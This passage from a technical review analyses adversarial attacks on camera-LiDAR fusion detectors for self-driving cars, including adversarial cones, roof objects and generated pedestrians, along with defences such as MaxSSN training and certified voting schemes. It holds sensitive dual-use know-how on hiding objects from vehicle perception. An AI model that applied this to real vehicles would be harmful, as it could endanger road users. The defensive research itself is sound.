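The cone's corners moved 3.3 centimetres on average, close to the maximum of 3.5 that the limit allows. This is about the size of the HDL-64E scanner's ordinary noise, but when Cao and colleagues moved the corners randomly by a similar amount, the cone went undetected in only 8% of scenes. The attack still succeeded 93% of the time when they tightened the limit to 1 centimetre, and 76% of the time at half a centimetre.

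These results show that an attacker can hide an object from a camera network by changing its shape, without repainting it, because the new shape alters its outline and shading in the image. They don't show how much each sensor contributed, since every change affected both inputs and success required both networks to fail. Cao and colleagues left fusion by neural networks for later work.

### The image's share of the effect

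Two other 2021 studies attacked neural fusion and tried to separate the effects of the two sensors. Tu and colleagues attacked MMF, a feature-level fusion model, on KITTI and on XENITH, a larger dataset from self-driving cars in North American cities. They placed a simulated object on car roofs and optimised it to hide every car in the dataset, as Abdelfattah and colleagues did in their attacks on EPNet and Frustum PointNets.

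The table gives the share of previously detected cars that the detector lost, meaning no box overlapped the car by more than 70%. The control is a random object for MMF and a plain grey sphere for the other two.

| Optimised through | MMF, KITTI | MMF, XENITH | EPNet | Frustum PointNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 5.7% | 5.1% | 5.5% | 24.4% |
| LiDAR | 8.0% | 9.5% | 5.9% | 34.2% |
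| Camera | 26.1% | 42.8% | 48.6% | 42.8% |
| Both | 32.8% | 43.2% | 63.2% | 55.6% |

In both feature-level fusion models, attacks through the camera achieved most of the joint attack's effect, while attacks through LiDAR did little better than the control. On XENITH, adding the LiDAR gradient gained less than half a percentage point. Both studies attribute this to brittle image features. *SABER* (2025), an attack on camera-only detectors, cites this earlier work's finding that image changes are efficient as a reason to leave out LiDAR.

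The camera and LiDAR attacks are less separate than they appear in the table. Tu and colleagues always put the object into both inputs and isolated one sensor only by blocking the gradient from the other. In their camera attack, the image gradient could still move the object's corners, which also changed the LiDAR points, so some of the damage may have come through LiDAR. The EPNet result may have the opposite bias. Its camera attack coloured a sphere 80 centimetres wide, but the joint attack could also stretch the object to 120 by 80 centimetres, which nearly doubles the area visible from behind. Some of the joint attack's 15-point gain may therefore come from the larger area available for adversarial colours.

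The attacker also had far more freedom with colour than with shape. Tu and colleagues' object had 24,000 colour values but only 486 coordinates, and the smoothness penalty applied only to the coordinates. A camera also records many more pixels of the object than a LiDAR records points. The studies show that colour was more effective than shape for this kind of object, but they don't show that camera features are inherently weaker.

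Tu and colleagues go further and conclude that adding a camera makes a detector more vulnerable. Their attack on a LiDAR-only detector made it miss 31.9% of cars on KITTI and 23.8% on XENITH. The joint attack on MMF made it miss a much larger share on XENITH, but less than one percentage point more on KITTI, so the conclusion rests on one dataset. The camera clearly helped against an attack through LiDAR alone, which made MMF miss fewer than 10% of cars on either dataset.

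The roof object also made MMF detect vehicles that did not exist, sometimes far from the object. This happened in 11.8% of trials on XENITH, compared with 4.2% for a random object. MMF attaches image features to LiDAR points by projecting the points onto the camera image. A point on a building 60 metres away can land a few pixels from the object, just above the car's roof. Each image feature depends on a patch of surrounding pixels, so the distant point receives features that the object has corrupted. Timing differences add to the error because the LiDAR scans continuously as it turns, while the camera captures its image in an instant.

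The objects did not transfer well. The object optimised on KITTI hid 14.2% of cars on XENITH, a third of the share hidden by the object optimised on XENITH, but still well above the control.

### AdvMTO and objects that persist over time

The 2021 studies treat each frame separately, but many newer detectors also use past frames. If an attack alters only the current frame, the detector may still find the object from earlier frames. AdvMTO, which Cui and colleagues published in November 2026, places a traffic cone at a fixed spot in a recorded scene and computes how it would have appeared in every past frame the detector uses.

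AdvMTO replaces the mesh with 15,819 small, flat, overlapping discs, each with a position, size, orientation, opacity and colour. Because each disc faces a definite direction, the program can push it straight outwards or inwards. For the camera, the program blends the discs' colours according to their opacity. For the LiDAR, it computes a depth image from the scanner's position and reads it along the scanner's 32 lines. It converts each depth into a distance along the ray by dividing by the cosine of the ray's angle from the image's forward axis, so a depth of 6 metres at 20 degrees becomes 6.39 metres. Finally, it adds 2 centimetres of noise and drops some points at random. The cone returns at most 34 points per sweep, so there is little LiDAR evidence to suppress.

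**Past LiDAR sweeps.** BEVFusion combines the current LiDAR sweep with nine earlier ones. As the vehicle moves, each sweep hits slightly different parts of the cone, so AdvMTO regenerates the points for every sweep. Cui and colleagues compared regenerating the points with two shortcuts, using the same pair of clean and adversarial cones for all three methods.

| Cone's LiDAR points | Confidence, clean cone | Confidence, adversarial cone | Success rate |
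|---|---|---|---|
| In the current sweep only | 0.327 | 0.191 | 77.9% |
| Copied from the current sweep into earlier ones | 0.395 | 0.246 | 58.6% |
| Regenerated for every sweep | 0.443 | 0.180 | 82.3% |

The attack succeeds when the detector's confidence in the cone falls below 0.3. Copying the points made the attack look much weaker than it was. Leaving the cone out of the past sweeps gave nearly the right final confidence, but even the clean cone then averaged only 0.327, so BEVFusion probably missed many of the cones counted as successes even before the attack.

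**Gradients through memory.** BEVFormer, the third detector in the study, uses only cameras. It keeps a top-down memory and updates it with each new set of pictures. The loss depends on the current detection, but the cone's colours also affected the memory through every earlier picture that contained it. The full gradient is a sum over all the pictures:

∇*L* for colour = Σⱼ (∂*X*ⱼ/∂*c*)ᵀ · ∂*L*/∂*X*ⱼ

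where *X*ⱼ is the set of pictures at time *j*. For an earlier time, ∂*L*/∂*X*ⱼ has to pass back through every memory update since then. A sequence contains 17 to 22 frames, so this takes much more computation than attacking a single frame.

Using the full gradient helped only slightly. It lowered the average confidence to 0.103 and succeeded in 155 of 181 placements, compared with 0.125 and 152 placements for the current picture's gradient alone. Whether the adversarial cone appeared in the earlier pictures mattered more. When those pictures contained the clean cone instead, the colours optimised with the full gradient lowered the confidence only to 0.239. This still hid the cone in 129 placements, so BEVFormer's memory weakens an attack that appears suddenly but usually doesn't stop it.

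Distance also had a large effect. In a separate test with colours tuned at 6.5 metres, BEVFormer's confidence was 0.068 at that distance but 0.596 at 10 metres. A car approaching this cone would probably detect it before the attack took effect.

### Colour and shape on two fusion models

The main results for the two camera–LiDAR detectors come from recorded nuScenes scenes that Cui and colleagues kept out of the optimisation. The last row is their adaptation of MSF-ADV, which uses one mesh per detector instead of one per scene.

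| Change to the cone | DeepInteraction, success | BEVFusion, success |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 22.89% |
| Shape | 33.80% | 60.24% |
| Colour and shape | 100% | 80.72% |
| MSF-ADV mesh, shape only | 72.54% | 3.01% |

The attack had a large colour budget of up to 102 of 255 levels. With a fifth of that budget, DeepInteraction's average confidence still fell by 76%. BEVFusion's fell by 15%, compared with 17% at the full budget, so stronger colours alone do not explain the attack's effect. Random colours that changed the image by a similar amount did not lower either detector's confidence. The attack could also change the cone's shape by up to 10 centimetres in one region, but not at the base.

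Cui and colleagues tried 450 placements, but these percentages cover only the 181 where all three detectors found the clean cone with a confidence of at least 0.3. BEVFusion's average confidence in those placements was only 0.443, so a drop of 0.15 was often enough for the attack to count as a success.

AdvMTO is also less of a joint gradient attack than the 2021 methods. On the fusion models, gradients adjust only the colours, while the LiDAR points stay fixed. The shape is chosen from 12 candidates. The best candidate hid the cone from BEVFusion in 60% of placements, compared with 3% for the gradient-optimised MSF-ADV mesh. BEVFusion was evidently vulnerable to a change of shape that the gradient search did not find. This is weak evidence against MSF-ADV, because the original method optimises a shape for each scene and Cui and colleagues had to adapt it to new detectors.

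When Cui and colleagues tested one sensor at a time, they used the finished cones, with both colour and shape altered. The falls in confidence mentioned earlier come from these tests. The table shows the number of placements in which the cone disappeared.

| Adversarial data from | DeepInteraction | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 181 of 181 | 44 of 180 |
| LiDAR | 51 of 181 | 116 of 180 |
| Both | 181 of 181 | 148 of 180 |

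Which input is weaker again depends on the model. DeepInteraction matches the 2021 studies, but BEVFusion doesn't, even though its camera data contained both the colour and shape changes while its LiDAR data contained only the shape changes. The type of object may also matter, since the detector gets only a few dozen LiDAR points from a cone, far fewer than from a car.

### Searching without gradients

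*Agent-OBJ*, also from November 2026, searches for adversarial pedestrians without gradients or a differentiable renderer. A generator builds a 3D pedestrian from a written description, and the language model Qwen2.5 edits the description to change the figure's shape, for example by adding a bag, or its clothing or colours. After each edit, the program inserts the new figure into a recorded nuScenes frame and reads the boxes and confidence values from the detectors YOLOv10x, which uses a single camera image, and MambaFusion, which combines cameras and LiDAR. The program keeps edits that improve a score based on low detector confidence, resemblance to real pedestrians, and similar results from four viewing angles.

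The attack makes 100 edits per frame, which takes 800 detector runs. The table shows how often the detectors missed the figure, across 50 frames from 10 scenes.

| Figure | YOLOv10x | MambaFusion | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generated pedestrian | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Random edits | 14.1% | 35% | 13.9% |
| *Agent-OBJ* | 68% | 96% | 64% |

MambaFusion missed a fifth of the generated pedestrians before any attack, so its 96% is partly due to trouble detecting generated pedestrians. A greedy search, which took the edit that improved the score most, fooled both detectors in 61.2% of trials. Most of the improvement over random edits therefore comes from using the detectors' scores rather than from the language model.

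This success seems to contradict Cao and colleagues, whose gradient-free genetic algorithm worked in only 9 of 100 scenes. The results probably differ because the methods search different things. The genetic algorithm had to coordinate the movements of every corner of a mesh, each limited to 2 centimetres per axis. *Agent-OBJ* chooses from about 60 phrases, and a single phrase can change the whole figure. Gradients are most useful for combining many small changes, while trial and error can be enough for a few large ones, as AdvMTO's 12 candidate shapes also suggest.

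*Agent-OBJ* reports a joint success rate of only 20.9% for MSF-ADV, but notes that its comparisons with earlier attacks assume different levels of access. The result therefore doesn't prove that searching works better than following gradients.

Keeping a model's weights secret is weak protection if an attacker can run the model and read its confidence values. An outsider may not have that access to a commercial car's model, and would then need objects designed against another model that also work on the car's. Generated pedestrians designed to evade MambaFusion also evaded BEVFusion in 98.7% of trials without further search. However, *Agent-OBJ* does not report how often ordinary generated pedestrians evade BEVFusion, so it is unclear how much of the 98.7% is due to the attack.

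### From digital insertion to real sensors

Nearly all of these results come from adding an object's computed pixels and LiDAR points to real recorded scenes. The table separates these results from tests in a driving simulator, where the whole scene is artificial, and from tests with physical sensors.

| Study | Digital insertion | Driving simulator | Physical sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 91–100% | 100 collisions in 100 runs | LiDAR on a vehicle; camera and LiDAR in miniature |
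| Tu and colleagues | 33–43% | None | None |
| Abdelfattah and colleagues | 56–63% | None | None |
| Cui and colleagues, fusion models | 81–100% | None | None |
| *Agent-OBJ* | 64% | None | None |

In the simulator, Cao and colleagues had Apollo drive towards the adversarial cone at 30 kilometres per hour. It hit the cone in all 100 runs, but stopped in all 100 runs with a normal cone. Unlike a single-frame test, this one required the attack to keep working as the car approached and to affect braking. However, the sensor data were still computed rather than measured.

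Their test on a real vehicle used only the LiDAR. An older Apollo LiDAR network detected an ordinary box in 84 of 99 frames and an adversarial box of the same size in 1 of 108. The difference is large, but consecutive frames from the same drive are similar, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials.

To test both sensors, Cao and colleagues built a model road with a cone about one seventh of its real size and scaled up the LiDAR measurements. At 20 positions, the two networks together detected the normal cone 19 times and missed the adversarial cone 18 times. Scaling up also multiplies the sensor's noise, so a 3-centimetre error becomes 20 centimetres. Noise alone can't explain the result, because the normal cone was subject to the same noise, but the LiDAR data differ from what a full-size cone would produce.

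Simulated LiDAR is cleaner than real LiDAR. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) explains that simulators such as CARLA, a driving simulator, trace rays to the scene's surfaces but often idealise how the sensor behaves. According to *MirrorGuard* (2026), a study of mirror attacks on LiDAR, CARLA assumes that every surface scatters light diffusely and assigns no calibrated reflectivity. A glossy object and a matt one of the same shape would then produce the same points, while a real scanner might lose some returns from the glossy one. AdvMTO makes a similar simplification by drawing the strength of the cone's returns from the same range at every distance. Its camera renderer also ignores whether something in the scene should hide the cone.

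Cheng and colleagues propose testing adversarial objects first on recorded data and then in simulation. In a small physical experiment, an object from their simulation also worked against a real LiDAR system, but they left physical tests out of their standard procedure because these are complex, expensive and hard to reproduce with different equipment. *OBJVanish* (2025) reports effective attacks on several LiDAR detectors in both simulated and real scenes. Both studies target detectors without a camera, so neither shows whether an object's colours would still work under real lighting and camera exposure.

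Yi Zhu, Chenglin Miao and colleagues (2024) came closest to a full test. In their abstract, quoted in Robophilosophy's *Malicious Attacks Against Autonomous Vehicles*, they report that two small objects continuously hid another vehicle from a real test vehicle that fuses camera, LiDAR and radar. Cui and colleagues leave testing AdvMTO with a manufactured cone and real sensors to future work.

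## How fusion design and training change attack success

Cui and colleagues put adversarial colours on a traffic cone, which hid it from DeepInteraction in every placement but from BEVFusion in fewer than a quarter of them. Both detectors use the same cameras and LiDAR, so much of the difference probably comes from how they combine the data and what they learned in training. In a linear model, we can calculate the effect of these choices exactly.

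### Averaging two sensors

Suppose a detector multiplies every camera value and every depth value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and reports a car if the total is above zero. An attacker may change each camera value by up to *ε*_c and each depth value by up to *ε*_d. Changing one camera value by the full budget, against the sign of its weight *w*, lowers the score by *ε*_c × |*w*|. The budget applies to each value separately, so the attacker can do this to all of them at once:

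largest drop = *ε*_c × Σ|*w*_c| + *ε*_d × Σ|*w*_d|

A single-input attack gets only one of the two terms. One step of the fast gradient sign method achieves the full drop.

Suppose a camera-only detector gives a car a score of 1, and an attack on the image can lower that score by 1.5, to −0.5, so the detector misses the car. A depth-only detector with the same numbers fails in the same way. Averaging the two detectors' scores halves the effect of each attack, so an attack on one sensor lowers the fused score by only 0.75, to 0.25, and the fused detector still reports the car. An attack on both sensors lowers the fused score by 1.5, to −0.5, and the fused detector misses the car.

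| Camera's share of the weight | Score after camera attack | Score after depth attack | Score after joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 80% | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| 100% | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

This detector withstands either single-input attack as long as neither sensor has more than two thirds of the weight, but no weighting helps against the joint attack.

Trained networks depart from this model in several ways. Training does not necessarily divide the weights evenly between the sensors. A network trained on both sensors is also not an average of two separate detectors, so its total sensitivity can be higher or lower than theirs. Most importantly, its effective weights change with the input, so an attacker who alters the camera image can make the network respond more strongly to the image, or less strongly to the LiDAR data, than it does in ordinary scenes.

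### What clean training data leaves undecided

Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, studied how training divides the weight. In their linear model, the correct answer is

*y* = *β*₁*z*₁ + *β*₂*z*₂ + *β*₃*z*₃

Only the camera records *z*₁, such as colour, and only the LiDAR records *z*₂, such as exact distance. Both record *z*₃, which could be whatever marks something as an object. The fusion model gives the camera's copy of *z*₃ a weight *g*₁ and the LiDAR's copy a weight *g*₂. Its predictions on clean data are perfect whenever *g*₁ + *g*₂ = *β*₃. A balanced model can therefore perform exactly as well on clean data as one that takes all the shared information from a single sensor.

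The table shows the results for the invented weights *β*₁ = 1, *β*₂ = 2 and *β*₃ = 3. The noise columns give the average squared error when random noise with a variance of 1 affects every value from one sensor. The attack columns give the largest drop when an attacker can change each value by up to 1.

| *g*₁ and *g*₂ | Camera noise | LiDAR noise | Camera attack | LiDAR attack | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
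| 0 and 3 | 1 | 13 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 3.25 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 2 and 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

A common way to make a model robust is to add noise to all its inputs during training. In this example, that gives the middle row, where the model is still weaker against LiDAR noise. Kim and Ghosh propose a different training loss, MaxSSN (maximum single-source noise), which adds noise to one sensor at a time, computes the loss for each case and keeps the largest. Minimising it gives the bottom row, where the model takes more of the shared information from the camera because the LiDAR already has the heavier private weight. If one sensor's private information matters much more than everything else, the best solution takes the shared information entirely from the other sensor.

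Their appendix repeats the analysis for attacks, using sums of absolute weights instead of squares. They conclude that if the sensors' private information is reasonably balanced, ordinary adversarial training on both sensors at once can also protect against single-input attacks. This protection is not guaranteed. The joint-attack column is 6 in every row, so the joint loss permits the balanced solution but does not favour it over the lopsided one.

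Nobody can identify the shared weights in a real network, so the MaxSSN training method changes the training data instead. It alternates between steps on clean data and steps that add noise to each sensor in turn, updating the network on whichever case has the larger loss. Kim and Ghosh tested it on AVOD with KITTI data, using very strong noise with a standard deviation of 191 colour levels for the image and 15 centimetres for the LiDAR coordinates. For cars of moderate difficulty, the original model's average precision fell from 72.7 to 41.8 when the noise affected its weaker sensor. Training with noise on both sensors raised that figure to 52.7, and MaxSSN raised it to 62.1. MaxSSN also cut the difference in precision between noise on one sensor and noise on the other from 22.4 points to 3.4, but average precision on clean data fell from 72.7 to 67.1.

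The fusion layer also affects robustness to noise. AVOD averages each camera channel with the LiDAR channel in the same position, even though the two may encode different features. The latent ensemble layer (LEL) instead learns which channels to mix. Without any training on noise, it raised the score under noise on the weaker sensor from 41.8 to 54.0, but lowered accuracy on clean data by 5 points.

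These results are for random noise, and they carried over only partly to attacks. In tests by Park and colleagues, an attack on the camera image still hid 80% of vehicles from a version of AVOD that used both MaxSSN and LEL.

### Early and late fusion on the same base detector

Most comparisons of fusion designs use detectors that differ in many other ways. To compare the designs more fairly, Wang and colleagues built four versions of one image detector, YOLOv4. One uses only the camera image, and another uses only the LiDAR data, as a depth map and a map of interpolation distances. The early-fusion version stacks the three colour channels and two LiDAR channels into one five-channel image. The late-fusion version processes the camera image and the LiDAR maps in separate networks, joins their final features and passes them to shared layers that predict the boxes. All four output 2D boxes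 for cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

Every version was trained from scratch on the Waymo data. The usual approach, starting from a network trained on photographs, might have made the detector rely on the camera image and ignore the LiDAR. On clean data, early fusion reached 0.361 mAP, late fusion 0.350, the camera-only version 0.322 and the LiDAR-only version 0.238.

The PGD attacks targeted the whole image, the parts of the image inside the boxes around cars, the whole LiDAR scan, or the LiDAR points inside those boxes. Against all four, the fusion models were more accurate than the version that used only the attacked sensor. The largest gains came against the LiDAR attacks and against whole-image attacks, where early fusion was far more robust than the camera-only version. Early fusion also clearly beat late fusion against whole-image attacks, but the two designs were nearly equal against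 the other three.

The advantage of early fusion is surprising, since late fusion keeps the LiDAR features untouched until the end. Wang and colleagues do not explain it. The first layers of the early-fusion network receive colour and depth together, so they might learn features that need support from both. The late-fusion network may contain a complete camera branch as fragile as a camera-only detector. Testing this idea would require measuring how much the attack changes the features at each layer.

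On KITTI, the results were mostly the same. Early fusion was extremely robust to LiDAR attacks there, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the model barely used the LiDAR data. Robustness to attacks on one sensor is only useful if the model also benefits from that sensor on clean data.

### Adversarial training on one sensor or both

Adversarial training is usually the most effective defence for models with a single input, but it worked surprisingly poorly when Wang and colleagues retrained their detectors on camera attacks, LiDAR attacks or both.

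After training on attacks against the whole image, the early-fusion model was less accurate under image attacks than before, except when the attacks were so strong that every model did badly. Its mAP on clean Waymo data fell from 0.361 to 0.200. The late-fusion model became somewhat more robust, but only to attacks on the whole image. In one example, the retrained late-fusion model drew a box around a car that was too large to show where the car ended.

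Much of the apparent loss of robustness may be a loss of ordinary accuracy. The retrained model has a clean mAP of 0.200, so it will normally score below the original under any attack that leaves the original above 0.200. Only strong attacks push the original below that level, and under those attacks the retrained model no longer scored worse. Comparing the share of clean accuracy that each model keeps under attack would separate the two effects.

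The KITTI results are milder. The table shows mAP on clean KITTI data after each kind of training. AVOD's scores cover only cars.

| Attacks used in training | Camera only | Early fusion | Late fusion | AVOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.441 | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.744 |
| Whole picture | 0.346 | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.685 |
| Picture, inside car boxes | 0.380 | 0.441 | 0.422 | 0.709 |
| Whole scan | – | 0.398 | 0.403 | 0.653 |
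| Scan, inside car boxes | – | 0.412 | 0.417 | 0.699 |
| Both sensors, everywhere | – | 0.424 | 0.405 | 0.672 |
| Both sensors, inside car boxes | – | 0.446 | 0.428 | 0.713 |

Training on whole-picture attacks reduced the early-fusion model's clean accuracy by 14% on KITTI, compared with 45% on Waymo. On Waymo, Wang and colleagues found that this training harmed the camera-only model no more than the fusion models, and they interpreted the severe side effects as specific to fusion. On KITTI, the camera-only model lost 22% of its clean accuracy, more than either fusion model. The drop to 0.200 is therefore not a general effect of adversarial training on fusion models. The KITTI models started from weights already trained on Waymo, which may have made the training more stable.

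**Harm to the other sensor.** Training on camera attacks made the models much more vulnerable to LiDAR attacks. The reverse was also true, but the effect was smaller. One possible explanation, based on the linear model, is that the network learns that the camera is unreliable and shifts weight to the LiDAR. With 20% of the weight on the camera and 80% on the LiDAR, the example detector survives a camera attack with a score of 0.7 but fails under a LiDAR attack, which lowers its score to −0.2. With equal weights, it would survive both.

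This account is incomplete, because a simple shift of weight should at least have protected the sensor used in training. Training did provide that protection against attacks on the whole scan, but not for early-fusion models when the camera image was attacked.

**Training on both.** Joint training avoided some of these problems. Early fusion became slightly more robust than the original fusion model to attacks on the whole picture and on the whole scan. Late fusion still did worse than the original under picture attacks, and every retrained fusion model did worse when the attack changed only the LiDAR points inside car boxes. Joint training worked better for AVOD, giving about the same protection against LiDAR attacks as training on LiDAR alone and much more protection against picture attacks.

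Joint training with attacks confined to the car boxes nearly always gave the best results, even against attacks on the whole picture or scan. Training with attacks on the whole picture or scan seems to make the detector too cautious, as the oversized box suggests. The training attacks used only one step and one budget per sensor, so training with a weaker attack on the whole picture might have worked as well as training with a strong one inside the boxes.

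The test sets contained only 202 Waymo frames and 118 KITTI frames, so small differences between the curves mean little. The finding that training on one sensor harms the other is more credible because it appeared on both datasets and in both AVOD and YOLOv4.

Recent work has reported better results from adversarial training, but for camera-only detectors rather than fusion models. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) attacks these detectors with an optimised pattern that covers a vehicle. The pattern lowered BEVFormer's detection score from 0.618 to 0.191, and fine-tuning on camouflaged vehicles restored it to 0.615. CVT's score fell from 0.609 to 0.307 and recovered to 0.567. The training and test images came from different camera positions, so the models did more than memorise views. They may still have learned to recognise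 the old pattern, so a harder test would optimise a new camouflage against the retrained models.

### Why other studies found less protection

Wang and colleagues conclude that fusion makes detectors more robust, but an attack on the colour input reduced RCFusion's accuracy to zero, and altered images made AVOD miss 94% of the vehicles. Stating exactly what each study compared resolves most of this conflict.

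Wang and colleagues mainly compare a fusion model with a model that uses only the attacked sensor. By that standard, adding LiDAR to cameras also protected against camera attacks in Zhu and colleagues' study, where BEVFusion kept far more accuracy under image attacks than the camera-only BEVFormer. Fusion does worse only in comparison with a LiDAR-only detector, which image attacks cannot affect, because adding a camera gives attackers another input to attack.

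The relevant comparison depends on what the designers would otherwise have built. In Wang and colleagues' 2D task, the LiDAR-only model performed worst on clean data, so leaving out the camera was never attractive. In 3D detection, LiDAR alone does well, so a camera adds less and the vulnerability it brings is harder to justify.

The studies also measure success differently. mAP averages over all objects and confidence thresholds, while the attack on AVOD kept adjusting the image until each vehicle disappeared, with no fixed limit on the change. A model can maintain a fairly high mAP when the attacker can make only small changes, yet miss nearly every car when larger changes are allowed. Wang and colleagues also attacked the box coordinates rather than the confidence, so their results are weaker evidence about attacks designed to hide a car.

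Training from scratch probably also helped. These detectors had to learn from both sensors from the start, whereas many other detectors add depth to an image network that already works well alone. Comparing the same YOLOv4 models with and without pretraining would test this.

### Attention, gating and top-down grids

Newer fusion models usually do more than stack their inputs. TransFusion, for example, proposes objects from LiDAR data, then uses attention to look up camera features for them. Zhu and colleagues attacked TransFusion and BEVFusion with PGD on images and point clouds together, using 16 combinations of perturbation budgets. BEVFusion was less vulnerable than TransFusion to point cloud attacks, but it was more vulnerable to image attacks and tended to be more vulnerable when both inputs were perturbed.

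This resembles the linear model with unequal weights, but if that model's sensors were equally fragile, a joint attack would cause the same loss however the weight was divided between them. BEVFusion's losses suggest that its camera features are the more fragile of the two, so relying on them more increases the total loss from a joint attack.

Patch attacks gave a similar ranking, with BEVFusion losing more accuracy than TransFusion. When patches covered 10% of each object and the attack optimised them separately for every frame, TransFusion's mAP fell from 67.2 to 46.5 and BEVFusion's from 68.5 to 29.1. Zhu and colleagues also tested objects visible to two neighbouring cameras, placing patches in 3D so that they appeared consistently in both views. In that test, TransFusion's nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in properties such as position and size, fell from 66.8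 to 62.8 and BEVFusion's from 66.4 to 50.8.

The top-down grid itself may be a weakness. The study's evidence comes from two camera-only detectors, BEVFormer, which uses such a grid, and DETR3D, which does not. Both process images with the same type of 101-layer network. An attack changed that network's output by nearly the same amount in both (4.80 and 4.75 on a normalised scale), yet BEVFormer lost more accuracy, so the difference must arise in later layers. Images of BEVFormer's grid show that the attack activated empty cells, which then became false objects. A grid that covers the whole scene gives an attacker many empty cells to fill. BEVFusion's grid also covers the whole scene, but its LiDAR features could help the later layers reject false objects, and the study did not separate the two effects.

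Models that use attention are not safer in general. Zhu and colleagues found that transformers handle ordinary image corruption better than convolutional networks do, but are no better at resisting attacks. Cui and colleagues fooled DeepInteraction, which also relies on attention, mainly through the camera. The network that processes the image matters too, since *Fusion is Not Enough* linked it to whether a patch on the road can hide nearby objects.

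**Gating.** A gate is a small network that sets how much weight each sensor gets for each input. For example, it can reduce the camera's weight at night, when the picture is dark. Kim and Ghosh note that earlier work on gating had not examined single-sensor faults in any depth.

A gate calculates its weights from data the attacker controls, so it can also make an attack worse. In the linear example, suppose a gate normally gives each sensor half the weight, but an altered picture can raise the camera's share to 90%. The camera attack then lowers the score by 1.35 instead of 0.75, and the detector misses the car. If the designers capped each sensor's share at 60%, the same attack would leave a score of 0.1, and the detector would still report the car. The cap would make the gate less useful in the dark, when the camera should get almost no weight. The odd-one-out fusion of Yang, Lin and colleagues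 instead trains the network to recognise which sensor disagrees with the others.

### Attacks made on a different model

Wang and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer among their YOLOv4 versions by computing an attack on one version and applying it to another. On images, transferred attacks did less damage than white-box attacks. On LiDAR, both did similarly little damage, so the LiDAR attacks may have worked mostly by disturbing the points, without exploiting anything specific to one model.

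Adversarial training helped more against transferred perturbations than against white-box attacks. After training on image attacks, the early-fusion model became clearly more robust to perturbations computed on a camera-only detector that had received the same training. Training on LiDAR attacks did not help in this way. Wang and colleagues also tried training the early-fusion model directly on the camera-only model's perturbations, but this ruined its accuracy on clean data.

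Zhu and colleagues found that attacks transfer better between detectors with similar architectures, and that using a top-down grid makes little difference to transfer. This suggests that shared components, such as the same type of image network, matter more than the fusion design. If so, keeping the weights secret would give less protection to a manufacturer that builds its detector from widely used public parts.

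*Agent-OBJ* fits that pattern. It searched for pedestrians that fool MambaFusion, and the ones it generated also evaded BEVFusion in 98.7% of trials. But these pedestrians are whole objects with unusual shapes and clothes, and anything one detector rarely saw in training may be hard for other detectors too. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether small perturbations transfer.

### Guarantees for every attack within a budget

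An attack's success rate gives only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability. A certified defence gives an upper bound by proving that, for a given input, no attack within a stated budget can change the model's answer.

**Voting on random pixels.** *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) provides such a guarantee for models with several inputs. The method runs the model many times, each time on only a small random sample of the colour pixels and a separate random sample of the depth pixels, and outputs the most common answer. If an attacker changes a few pixels, most samples contain none of them, so most votes stay the same.

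Let *q* be the probability that a sample contains no changed pixel. The attack can affect at most a share 1 − *q* of the votes. In the worst case, all of these move from the leading answer to the runner-up, so the result is safe if the leader is ahead by at least

2 × (1 − *q*)

This leaves out a tiny rounding term. For *r*₁ changed colour pixels and *r*₂ changed depth pixels, *q* is approximately

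(1 − *k*₁/*n*₁)^*r*₁ × (1 − *k*₂/*n*₂)^*r*₂

where *k* is the number of pixels in a sample and *n* the number in the whole image.

MMCert was tested on a network that uses colour and depth to decide which pixels of a KITTI picture are road. Each image has 465,750 pixels, and each sample keeps 9,000 colour pixels and 1,000 depth pixels. If an attacker changes 10 pixels in each image, *q* is 0.805, and the top answer must lead by 39 percentage points to be guaranteed. Even a unanimous vote can guarantee the answer against at most 31 changed pixels in each image, fewer than the 36 in a 6 by 6 patch.

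How the sample is divided between the sensors determines which one gets the stronger guarantee. With these settings, a unanimous vote tolerates at most 35 changed pixels if the attacker changes only colour, but 322 if the attacker changes only depth, because each sample contains so few depth pixels. MMCert therefore recommends sampling fewer pixels from the sensor that is easier to attack, as long as accuracy on clean data does not suffer.

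The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model and sets the chosen pixels to any value. It does not cover an attack that changes every pixel by one level. It applies only to the voting system, which runs the network 100 times per input. Because the vote shares are estimates, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty.

On the road task, MMCert certified more pixels than an older method that samples from both images as if they were one, at every ratio of colour to depth changes tested. In a test on recognising emotions from video and sound, MMCert guaranteed a correct answer for over 40% of recordings when an attacker could change 8 picture frames and 8 audio frames, while the older method guaranteed none. At 10 frames of each, MMCert could no longer guarantee a correct answer for any recording, although an attack might still fail on some.

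**Rotating and moving a car.** *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies 3D detectors against an attacker who may turn the car ahead by any angle, or place it at any distance, within set ranges. Either change alters the camera image and the LiDAR points together. The defence adds random noise to both inputs many times and takes the median confidence and box coordinates.

No computer can test every angle, so the method tests closely spaced ones and bounds what can happen in between. Let *M*_c be the largest distance between the picture at any angle and the picture at the nearest tested angle, and *M*_d the same for the points. The noise levels are *σ*_c and *σ*_d. For any angle in the range, the median confidence is at least as high as a lower percentile of the confidence at one of the tested angles. That percentile is

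Φ(−√(*M*_c²/*σ*_c² + *M*_d²/*σ*_d²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two ratios are 0.6 and 0.8, the root is 1 and the percentile is the 16th. The guarantee is then the lowest 16th percentile among the tested angles. More noise brings the percentile closer to the median, but it also makes the detector less accurate.

Huang and colleagues tested two camera–LiDAR detectors and two single-sensor detectors in the CARLA simulator, with 62 scenarios for each type of change. The table gives the share of scenarios in which they could guarantee a confidence of at least 0.8, and the share in which they could guarantee at least 50% overlap between the predicted and true boxes.

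| Detector | Confidence, car turned up to 30° | Overlap, car turned up to 30° | Confidence, car at 10–15 m | Overlap, car at 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon (camera) | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
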